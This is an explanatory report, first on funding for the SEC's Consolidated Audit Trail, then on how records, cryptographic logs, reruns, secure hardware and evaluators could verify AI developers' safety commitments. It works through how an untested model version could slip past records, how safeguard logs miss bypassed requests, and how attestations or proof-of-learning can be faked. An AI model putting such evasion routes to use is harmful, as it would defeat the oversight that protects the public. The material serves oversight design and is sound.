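CAT LLC called dividing costs by benefit "not appropriate or practical", because the system is meant to help the whole market. The objection is reasonable, since a broker's gain from better policing of its rivals is hard to measure. Dividing costs according to who causes them would be easier, at least for late reports and corrections, which the processor can count.

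### The court's decision in July 2025

The American Securities Association, the brokers' group that also opposes individual customer codes, challenged the 2023 funding order in court. On 25 July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit set the order aside as "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not properly reasoned. It found two faults:

1. The SEC had not explained why it let the SROs pass their third of the costs on to brokers. The court pointed to fees that FINRA had created to recover its own share.
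2. The SEC had left the CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis. By 2023 these were far above the 2016 estimate.

The decision was narrow. The court didn't object to charging for executed shares or to splitting the fee into thirds, and the challengers hadn't argued that either was unreasonable. The court also left open whether the SEC could allow pass-through fees if it gave good reasons.

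The court also delayed the effect of its ruling, because otherwise the CAT would have had no way to divide its costs between SROs and brokers. On 5 September 2025 the SROs filed a nearly identical funding model with a new limit on pass-through fees. Later that month the SEC approved temporary cost cuts for the CAT (InvestmentNews, *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*, 2025).

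The new model was not ready when the court's judgment took effect on 1 December. Six days earlier, CAT LLC had told firms that it would send no more monthly invoices until further notice, which left it dependent on its reserve. The company warned the SEC that its survival was uncertain and that nobody should assume the SROs would lend it more money once the reserve ran out.

In 2023, Citadel Securities had called a similar warning an attempt to coerce the SEC into approving a bad proposal. The later warning was harder to dismiss because the invoices had stopped. At the 2026 budget's average of $13 million a month, the first four months of that year would have cost about $52 million. The next regular fee, CAT Fee 2026-1, was designed to recover costs only from 1 May to 31 December 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Self Regulatory Organizations Financial Industry Regulatory Authority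 Inc Notice of Filing* (2026).

### A temporary answer in March 2026

The SEC approved the revised model on 16 March 2026. It kept the equal thirds and the executed share formula but made two main changes.

First, an SRO may not create a new fee that directly passes its CAT costs on to its members. This addresses the court's objection to FINRA's fees, but an SRO can still try to raise an existing fee. The SEC said that any increase would have to be reasonable, equitable and not unfairly discriminatory, and that it would judge each one when an SRO filed it.

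Suppose an exchange owes $3 million for the CAT. It can't add a "CAT recovery fee" to its members' bills, but it could propose to raise its membership fees by a total of $3 million. The members would pay the same amount either way. The ban may still restrain exchanges somewhat, because brokers can send orders elsewhere if an exchange becomes too expensive. It does less to restrain FINRA, which has no direct competitor.

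The SEC defended this by arguing that SROs, like brokers, must decide how to fund their share, and that the plan has never controlled which customers or members ultimately pay. In 2016 the SEC had already predicted that investors would bear some or most of the CAT's cost. It also analyzed what would happen if brokers paid for everything, because the court had faulted it for not addressing that possibility.

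Second, the SROs may not bill brokers after 31 March 2028. The SEC added this limit because it was still reviewing the whole CAT. FINRA and Cboe had asked it to consider a temporary solution, while CAT LLC wanted a lasting one. Without a new rule or an amendment to the plan, brokers will stop contributing in 2028.

The limit also covers past costs, so the SROs may never recover some of their old loans. At the assumed volume of 6.5 trillion, the historical assessment would bring in only about $8.7 million a year from brokers.

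### What the SEC proposed in November

The SEC's proposal would repeal Rule 613 and end the joint plan's role in the CAT. A new Rule 17a-26 would require the exchanges, FINRA and brokers to report to the SEC or an organization it chooses.

| | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Rule 613 | Rule 17a-26 |
| Who owns and runs the CAT | The SROs, through their company | The SEC |
| Who receives the reports | The SROs' Plan Processor | The SEC or its designee |
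| Who pays for the system | SROs and brokers, through CAT fees | The SEC, with money from Congress |
| What firms report | Orders, quotes and trades | Substantially the same data |

The new rule's number suggests that it is based on section 17 of the Exchange Act, which lets the SEC demand records, while Rule 613 relies heavily on the SEC's power to make SROs act jointly. The change could therefore weaken the argument that the SEC has no authority to make the SROs build and operate the CAT. It wouldn't address the claim that collecting everyone's trades is an unreasonable search.

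The proposal would also put clock rules into federal regulation. Legis1 reported that firms would have to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, or within one second for clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports. They would also have to check the clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years. Brokers already have a 50-millisecond limit, but exchanges have had a much tighter one.

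### Where the $100 million saving comes from

*SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reported that the SEC was moving to remove more than $100 million in annual operating costs. Most or all of that saving seems to come from earlier cuts.

Atkins, the SEC chairman, had already used the same figure in April 2026, seven months before the SEC made its proposal. He said that recent reforms had reduced the CAT's projected operating costs by more than $100 million a year, according to AllMind's *SEC Seeks Public Comment on the Consolidated Audit Trail*.

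The budgets fit this explanation. The 2026 budget, which CAT LLC's *CAT Financial and Operating Budget* dates to December 2025, is about $92 million below the first 2025 budget. In March 2026 the SEC approved further cuts, which could account for the remaining $8 million or more. Atkins said at the time that there were "still many more steps to be taken" (SEC, 2026).

A second saving of $100 million would be much harder to find. It would leave only $56 million a year, almost exactly the SEC's 2016 estimate, to handle far more data. Changing the owner would remove little of the computing work, since firms would report mostly the same information. It might save on lawyers and committee meetings, but those are a small part of the budget.

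The SEC could still save more in the long run, because it could drop a function as soon as it decided the function wasn't worth the cost. The savings would depend on those later decisions, and regulators might lose something useful.

### Would taxpayers pay?

Money from Congress doesn't have to come from taxpayers. Under section 31 of the Exchange Act, exchanges and FINRA already pay the SEC a fee on the value of securities sold in their markets. The SEC adjusts the rate so that the fees roughly match what Congress gives it each year. The exchanges and FINRA generally collect the money from brokers, who often charge it to their customers.

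If Congress added the CAT's $156 million to the SEC's budget in the usual way, section 31 fees would probably rise by the same amount. If sales covered by the fee totaled $200 trillion a year, the CAT would add 78 cents per $1 million of sales, or less than a cent for an investor who sells $10,000 of stock.

The cost would still fall on the market, but on different traders, because CAT fees depend on the number of shares traded, while section 31 fees depend on their value.

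| Sale of 10,000 listed shares | Total CAT fee for current costs, at the assumed rate | Added section 31 fee, at the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|
| At $2 a share | 24 cents | 1.6 cents |
| At $200 a share | 24 cents | $1.56 |

With a fee based on trade value, traders in low-priced stocks would probably pay less than they do now, and traders in high-priced stocks would pay more. This seems somewhat fairer to investors, but the fee would have even less to do with the cost of processing an order.

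The larger advantage is that Congress would set a limit. Citadel Securities objected in 2023 that CAT fees were outside brokers' control, while section 31 fees depended on an annual budget set by Congress. The SEC would also have to weigh the CAT against its other spending.

### Dependence on a yearly budget

An annual limit could also leave the CAT short of money. The number of events rose by about a third between 2023 and 2024. If costs grew at that rate from their 2026 level, the SEC would need another $51 million within a year. Under the current model, the Operating Committee can raise the fee rate, but with an annual limit the SEC might have to ask Congress for more money, take it from other work, or process less data.

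Congress could refuse to fund the CAT or attach conditions, such as a ban on spending on customer codes. Supporters of the CAT may see this as a threat to surveillance, while opponents may see it as proper democratic control, since Congress has never voted specifically for the CAT. A late budget could also interrupt work on the system, although a contractor the SEC had paid in advance could continue for a while.

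The current arrangement has not been very secure either, since one court decision stopped the CAT's invoices for months. Funding from Congress would end the recurring disputes over how to divide the costs, but it would expose the CAT to disputes over the federal budget.

The SEC would also need enough skilled staff to manage one of the world's largest collections of financial data. In August 2026, before the proposal came out, Atkins said the agency would evaluate whether it had the resources to take over (Roland, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, 2026).

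The SEC could keep the present contractor, FINRA CAT. SIFMA recommended that the SEC fund the CAT through its budget request to Congress and suggested that FINRA CAT could operate the system. Keeping FINRA CAT would avoid another change of contractor like the one in 2019, but the SEC would still need people who could judge the contractor's work and prices.

### Who supports it, and who could lose access

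The idea has unusually wide support. Legis1 reports that SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and the exchange MEMX all backed funding from Congress in their responses to the April concept release. SIFMA (2026) also supported the November proposal. These organizations disagreed strongly about how to divide the fees, but all would like to stop paying them. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that the current funding model is unpopular than that the SEC would run the CAT well.

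The American Securities Association, which won the 2025 case, welcomed the proposal too. Its president, Chris Iacovella, called the CAT a "honeypot of sensitive investor information", according to Randall. But moving the data to the SEC wouldn't make them less attractive to thieves.

The SROs worry most about access to the CAT, because repealing Rule 613 would end their guaranteed use of it unless the SEC wrote a new guarantee. They would still have to police their members, and Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for all SROs to have equal access.

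Equal access to the data matters especially if FINRA CAT stays on as the contractor. If FINRA could search the data faster or more fully than the exchanges, those that already pay FINRA for surveillance might have little choice but to buy more of it. The SEC could prevent this by giving every SRO the same search tools and delivery times. Because SROs would no longer have a vote, the SEC would also need a way for them to object before it removed a function they use.

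The public can comment on the proposal, file S7-2026-40, until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not said when it will adopt a final rule. Brokers' fees end on 31 March 2028, halfway through the federal budget year that starts on 1 October 2027. Congress would have to provide the money for that year, and the SEC would have to take over the contracts before the fees stop. If either is late, the SEC will have to extend a funding model it approved as temporary or leave the SROs to cover the whole cost.

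## Records that would show whether an AI developer kept its safety commitments

A rule tells brokers what to report to the CAT and by when, but AI developers write most of their own safety rules. A developer's safety framework is its published commitments on testing models for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards it will then apply. To check whether a developer kept these commitments, an outsider needs compliance records. Developers currently hold nearly all the data that could go into these records.

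### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it determines that a model its staff already use poses certain risks far beyond those of earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It also promises to maintain or improve its current protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons.

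OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new capabilities that could cause severe harm, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says it tests covered models before deployment, holds back any whose remaining risk is too high, and documents why it accepted the risk of the others.

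These documents mix firm promises with recommendations and goals. Anthropic's policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that the company says it can't follow alone. The policy also describes the goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments".

Safety commitments also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a compliance record has to identify which version applied at the time. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by keeping old versions and lists of changes online. For example, its roadmap page shows that in May 2026 the company moved the deadline for a security project from 15 May to 30 September.

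### Four promises and what would prove them

| Promise | Events to record | Identifiers and times | Who holds the data now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Saving the model, each test, the decision, the release | Model version, test version, decision number; when the test ended and use began | The developer, plus outside testers for their own tests |
| Keep a safeguard active during use | Each change to the safeguard, each exemption, daily counts of requests | Safeguard version, model version, product, customer; start and end of each change | Mainly the developer |
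| Protect model weights to a stated level | Each copy or use of the weights, each approval, each trial attack | Weight file, machine, person, approval number; time of each event | The developer and any company that hosts its computers |
| Report an incident in time | First warning, each handover inside the company, the decision to report, the report | Incident number, model version; time of each step | The developer; the regulator has only the report |

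Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers to block dangerous ones. A classifier's own log can't prove that it was always on, because a request that bypasses it leaves no entry. Citigroup's blue sheets likewise didn't show that trades were missing.

A better check compares the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifier screened. If the model answered 50 million in a day and the classifier screened 49 million, the developer must show that customers with an exemption sent the other million. Developers have a financial reason to cut corners on safeguards. For example, Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

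The record must also state where the model was running, because safeguards differ by setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated test environments during research, close monitoring when employees use a model, and protection against misuse once the public can use it.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. Logs can show that two people approved each copy, but not that the protections would stop a foreign intelligence service, and a thief who gets around the logging leaves no entry. Trial attacks by hired hackers are better evidence, though a failed attack may only mean that the hackers weren't good enough.

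The stated security level matters too, because it usually refers to a type of attacker. In 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its main security standard covers, so if one stole the model weights, the company would not necessarily have broken its promise.

For incident reports, it is hard to establish when the reporting period began. Citigroup told the SEC about its missing trades about a month after its reporting committee heard of them, but nine months after its technicians found them. Anthropic's 30-day limit starts when the company itself makes a determination about a model. An outsider therefore needs the time of the first warning and of each step after it.

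### From training run to first use

In this hypothetical example, a developer promises to test the hacking ability of every model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations (steps of arithmetic) to train. A safety committee must approve the result before employees use the model. A model fails if it solves 50 or more of the test's 100 tasks.

| Record | Time | Source | Event | Own ID | Key that joins it to another record |
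|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 April, 09:00 | Training system | Ends run T6 after 9 × 10²⁵ operations and saves the model | V1 | Run T6 |
| 2 | 2 April, 09:00 | Training system | Starts further training of the saved model | T7 | Parent V1 |
| 3 | 2 May, 06:00 | Training system | Ends the run after 2 × 10²⁵ operations and saves the model | V2 | Run T7 |
| 4 | 4 May, 10:00 | Testing system | Starts the hacking test | E9 | Version V2 |
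| 5 | 8 May, 17:00 | Testing system | Ends the test with 10 of 100 tasks solved | E9 | |
| 6 | 9 May, 15:00 | Safety committee | Approves internal use | D4 | Evaluation E9 |
| 7 | 10 May, 09:00 | Internal server | Opens the model to employees | S5 | Version V2, decision D4 |

An outsider would start with record 7, because the promise is about what happens before use.

1. The version key shows that employees are using V2.
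2. V2 came from run T7, which started from V1, which came from run T6. The two runs add up to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the promise applies.
3. Test E9 was on V2 and ended on 8 May, before anyone used the model.
4. Decision D4 relied on E9 and came before the model opened.

The developer has kept its promise. The CAT uses the same method to link an order's records, but the clocks here can be much less precise because these events are hours or days apart.

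### What a missing version number hides

Suppose that on the evening of 9 May, after the committee's approval, engineers give V2 a few more hours of training on hacking exercises and save the result as V3. The next morning the server loads V3 instead of V2. If record 7 names V3, a search for tests of V3 finds none, and the violation is obvious.

Without the version in record 7, the only key left is D4, which leads to E9, a genuine test that ended 40 hours before the model opened. The dates are all in the right order, so the untested model appears to have passed. A longer test report wouldn't help, because the test's only problem is that it was run on a different model.

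Leaving "Parent V1" out of record 2 would hide a different violation. Run T7 used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold, so the promise wouldn't seem to apply to V2 and the developer could skip the test. The large trader rule has a similar gap when a customer stays under the limit at each of two brokers. California's AI law closes the gap for AI models by adding the operations used in any further training to those of the original run.

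A developer can use a fingerprint as the version number, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights with a standard formula. Changing even one weight changes the code, and anyone with the weights file can recalculate it. But an outsider also needs evidence that the server is running that file, which the fingerprint alone doesn't provide.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a working system's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic (the pieces of text its models read and write) so it can detect changes. It says it has already caught one harmless glitch this way.

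Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. It plans to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. Such records could include the whole chain in the example. The company has promised to publish noteworthy findings from this work, but not the records themselves.

Checks before internal use may still come too late if a model can do damage during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In the example, this requirement would add a decision before record 2 and perhaps others during run T7.

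All seven records come from one company, so the chain is better at exposing mistakes and carelessness than deliberate fraud, unless someone outside the company can confirm parts of it.

### What developers must disclose today

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the information | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | The European Commission's AI Office | Reports with some test samples, and underlying records on request |
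| California's SB 53 | In force | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The public and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Summaries and incident reports |
| US framework of June 2026 | Voluntary | The federal government | Early access to models |

The EU rules come closest to the SEC's power to inspect brokers' records. The AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the EU market. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each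 relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

The Act also lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate models itself, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't cooperate. Under the code, developers have two to 15 days to first report a serious incident, depending on the harm. But these duties mainly concern models on the EU market, so a version that only the developer's employees use may not be covered.

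SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A promise in that framework is therefore legally binding. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its SB 53 framework. Anthropic uses a document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so breaking that policy would not necessarily break California law.

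Under SB 53, large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. About every three months, they also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If they redact anything, they must keep the full text for five years, but they don't have to send the state their test logs.

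The RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Later amendments brought the law closer to SB 53.

The federal framework comes from a June 2026 executive order that called for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Access lets officials run their own tests, but it doesn't show what the developer did before then. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether participants also hand over records.

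In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a separate one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

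None of these rules would reliably expose the switch from V2 to V3. A quarterly summary for California could truthfully describe the test of V2 and omit V3. The developer would be breaking the law if the promise was in its SB 53 framework, but the state would probably need a whistleblower or an investigation to find out. The AI Office could ask for the deployment records if the model was within its jurisdiction, but it would need some reason to ask, as regulators did with blue sheets.

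Anthropic has also volunteered information, but mostly as descriptions and totals. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's review process before internal deployment, but that doesn't prove that every model version went through it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures may be useful for following the industry's progress, but they can't show whether a particular model went untested.

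*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside AI companies.

### Why a test is harder to record than an order

"Tested for hacking ability" has no standard meaning, whereas a cancellation of 1,000 shares means the same thing at every exchange. The result of a hacking test can depend on how many tries the testers give the model at each task. Suppose the model in the example has a 10% chance of solving each task in one try. With one try per task, it solves about 10 of 100, well below the limit of 50. With ten independent tries, its chance of solving a task at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so it solves about 65 tasks and fails the test.

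Anthropic (2026) still lists two kinds of lapse that the company found in 2024, after its policy's first year. It had finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, which anyone with the two dates could have noticed. In some evaluations, its testers had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and using the best one. An outsider would have needed the test settings and enough expertise to notice the omission. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

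Whether a model has crossed a threshold can be even harder to settle. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In February 2026 the company decided that its latest model had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

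In November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a document dated one day earlier, the company said it didn't think its newest released model had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model. Even a perfect record of who made each decision, when, and on what evidence wouldn't show whether the decisions were right.

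OpenAI also relies on judgment. It sets performance levels in advance, but it makes a "holistic judgment" when finally deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it was. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company decided in September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. A record could show whether those safeguards were in place before release, but an outsider would need the evaluations themselves to judge whether an earlier model should have been rated Critical.

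### Would standard records reward form over substance?

Critics of standard records could point to Anthropic's evaluations, which finished three days late. The company said the extra time led to better tests, and it responded by extending the interval between evaluations to six months. A regulator that checked only dates would have preferred a worse test that finished on time. Anthropic's policy already provides for a yearly outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", a kind of review that a developer could pass with complete records of weak tests.

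Standard forms may also go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, partly because fixed tests might miss new risks. Anthropic argued in a statement on its SB 53 framework that federal standards should be lightweight and flexible so that they can adapt. The company has an interest in lighter rules, but it is right that tests change quickly. Even a simple threshold based on training operations may not last. Anthropic warned in a June 2026 policy proposal that developers may come to need fewer operations to train a dangerous model.

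A more serious objection is that developers could respond by promising less. They write their own frameworks, so they could make their promises too vague to break. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If regulators punished every missed date, developers might replace more of their dates with goals. The law would then have to set some minimum commitments itself, as the SEC's rules do for brokers.

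The case for standard records is even stronger because some of the most important violations don't involve judgment. Whether someone tested a model, switched off a safeguard, or filed a report on time is a matter of fact. SB 53 has made it illegal for large developers to break their published frameworks, but California can't enforce that well without a way to establish such facts.

Market regulators also have to make judgments. An order record can't settle whether a broker sought the best price or whether a trader placed an order intending to cancel it, but regulators could hardly decide either question without the record. Test records could help in the same way. If record 5 showed that the model had one try at each task, an expert could object that real hackers would make many attempts, and could ask the developer to rerun the test.

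Developers could use a standard format for the facts common to all tests, such as versions, times, decisions and the number of attempts. They could keep the tasks, the model's answers and the reviewers' reasoning in whatever form suits the test, as long as each file carries the version's fingerprint. The standard would then not need to change for each new kind of test, and an expert who doubted a result could find the evidence behind it.

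## How AI compliance records could be corroborated, held and paid for

The CAT can catch a false report by comparing two firms' reports of the same order, but most of what an AI developer does internally has no second party to report it. This includes training a model, testing it, and loading it onto a server for the developer's own staff.

In the earlier example, the developer tested only model V2 but deployed V3, which had a few hours' extra training. To catch the switch, an outsider needs either another party who saw part of what happened or a technical method that makes false records hard to produce.

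### What cloud and chip companies can confirm

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and a large training run uses so many chips that the bill is evidence the run took place. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that. Run T6, with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, would then take 62.5 million chip-hours, and run T7 another 13.9 million. If the developer reported only T7, the bill would include 62.5 million chip-hours that didn't match any reported job.

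The developer could say those chips were answering customers' questions, and the bill alone couldn't disprove it. Accounting for computing power therefore works only if the developer must assign every chip-hour to a declared job and outsiders can check some of those assignments. The total also depends on the assumed efficiency. At 30% instead of 40%, the same 76.4 million chip-hours would come to 8.25 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold, so the promise to test wouldn't apply.

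This method can't detect the switch to V3, because six extra hours on the roughly 19,400 chips used for T7 would add about 116,000 chip-hours, or 0.15% of the total.

Chip makers know even less, because they can confirm how many chips they sold but not how buyers used them. A developer with its own data centers has no cloud company to contradict it. Some cloud companies also own stakes in the developers they serve, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google do in Anthropic.

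### What evaluators, officials and employees can confirm

An outside evaluator that runs its own test has its own record of the model version, date and score. That record would confirm records 4 and 5 in the example, but not which model the employees used afterwards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists other things that evaluators miss if they see only the finished model. The worst damage may happen while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo Research is a safety organization that tests models for deceptive behavior and wants the deeper access it recommends, but these limits follow from testing only the finished model.

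Evaluators can also read a developer's private evidence and say whether its public statements match. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers could not have worked out from the public report.

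The evaluator still depends on the developer for facts it can't observe. For an earlier review, METR (2025) gave Anthropic a checklist to confirm the assumptions that mattered most to the assessment, but METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

Government testers can confirm how a model behaved in their own tests, and they may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that private evaluators don't. But they have limited capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposed framework that would require a test by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation before each release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect unless the center had enough staff and tools to finish its tests on time.

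Employees are outsiders' only source on events that were never recorded. An engineer who loaded V3 knows that nobody tested it. OpenAI says its rules let employees report to government agencies, and employees have had an anonymous reporting line since 2024. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith. AIWI presses AI companies to publish such policies, and its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called this one the most comprehensive among the leading developers. But the engineer might not know about the promise to test, and employees might not notice if an automated system makes the switch overnight.

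### Commitments and tamper-evident logs

Cryptography can stop a developer from rewriting its records later without being detected. A fingerprint is a code calculated from a file's contents, and it works for any file, not only for model weights. On 8 May the developer fingerprints the full record of test E9, including the model version, settings and answers, and sends the code to an outsider. In November a regulator asks for the record, recalculates the code and compares it with the one the outsider holds to see whether anyone has changed the record.

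This is called a commitment, and it reveals almost nothing about the record if the developer mixes in a secret random number. Without one, an outsider could work out a short record by trying every likely version, as a thief could do with Social Security numbers in the CAT's customer system.

A tamper-evident log extends the idea to a sequence of records. The developer's software combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one code stands for the entire log. Deleting or altering any entry changes that code. To prove that a record belongs to a log of a million entries, the developer needs to show only about 20 intermediate codes. Web browsers have long relied on public logs built this way to expose fraudulent website certificates, so the method works at a large scale.

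Both methods prove that a record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed, but they can't prove that the record was true or reveal an event that nobody logged. Citigroup's blue sheet software would have passed such a check because it left the missing trades out from the start. A dishonest developer could also show different logs to different outsiders, so the outsiders must compare the final codes they receive.

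Skipping the log gets harder if the server loads only models that have an entry in it. The developer in the example would then have to log V3 or deliberately disable the control, and either would leave more evidence for an investigator.

### Rerunning pieces of the work

A regulator may also want to know whether a logged training run produced the model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed that the developer save copies of the model during training, along with the order of the data. A verifier can then start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether it arrives at the next copy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied a similar idea to rules on large training runs, with the chips occasionally saving copies for an inspector.

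The verifier can rerun a random sample instead of the whole run. Suppose T7 has 1,000 stretches and the developer falsified 20 of them. A verifier who reruns 100 chosen at random has about an 88% chance of including at least one falsified stretch. This would take a tenth of the original computing, or about 1.4 million chip-hours, and cost $2.8 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

Even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same training rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang and colleagues, who included some of the method's inventors, broke the original version and described the problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh,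 2024) reports exact matches across different types of chip, but the larger of its two models had only 117 million weights. Leading models are thousands of times bigger and train on many thousands of chips at once.

Even a perfect rerun of T7 would confirm only that T7 produced V2. To find out that the server was running V3, the verifier has to check the server's answers. Models choose each word partly at random, but a verifier who has the model and the random numbers can repeat the choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to tell an original model from a cheaper, compressed copy after about 300 tokens of output.

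If the verifier reran a sample of the server's answers on V2, differences beyond ordinary rounding would suggest that another model had written the originals. Anthropic's prototype for checking which weights produced an output serves the same purpose. This kind of check looks like the most direct technical answer to the V3 problem, though a few hours of extra training may change a model's answers less than compression does. The verifier also needs a copy of the weights, which are what the developer most wants to protect.

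### Asking questions inside a sealed machine

A secure environment could let the verifier use the weights or the records without seeing them. Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor also signs a statement of which program it is running. A regulator and a developer could agree on a program that searches the deployment log for any model without a finished test. The developer would load its records, and the regulator would receive only the list of those models, which in the example would contain V3.

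*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard AI tests this way on Llama 3.1, an openly available model. The tester didn't have to reveal the questions, and the model's owner didn't have to hand over the model.

The main weakness is physical access. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from secure environments made by Intel and AMD. With those keys, an attacker could forge the signed statement. An AI developer that owns the server has the physical access needed to do this. A neutral host could run the machine instead, or inspectors could seal it. As with commitments, the program can search only the records the developer gives it.

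*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) reviewed chip features, separate monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. It concluded that governments could eventually combine them to check large-scale AI work, but that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. Commitments and logs, however, are cheap and well understood, and developers could adopt them now.

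### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

Auditors with enough access can check whether a record matches reality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited examination of a particular system to continuous checks using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Readers could better judge how far to trust an audit's conclusion if the level were stated. For example, a report of no problems from auditors who saw two weeks of selected documents would not rule out the switch to V3.

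Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators start from a specific claim by the developer and try to prove it true or false. "We test every model before employees use it" is one such claim, and a single counterexample would disprove it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on each leading developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In November he included them in his proposal for a federal law, which would also set two kinds of limit on the pace of development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democrats, who take control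 of Congress in January, may be more receptive, but that the White House could still resist.

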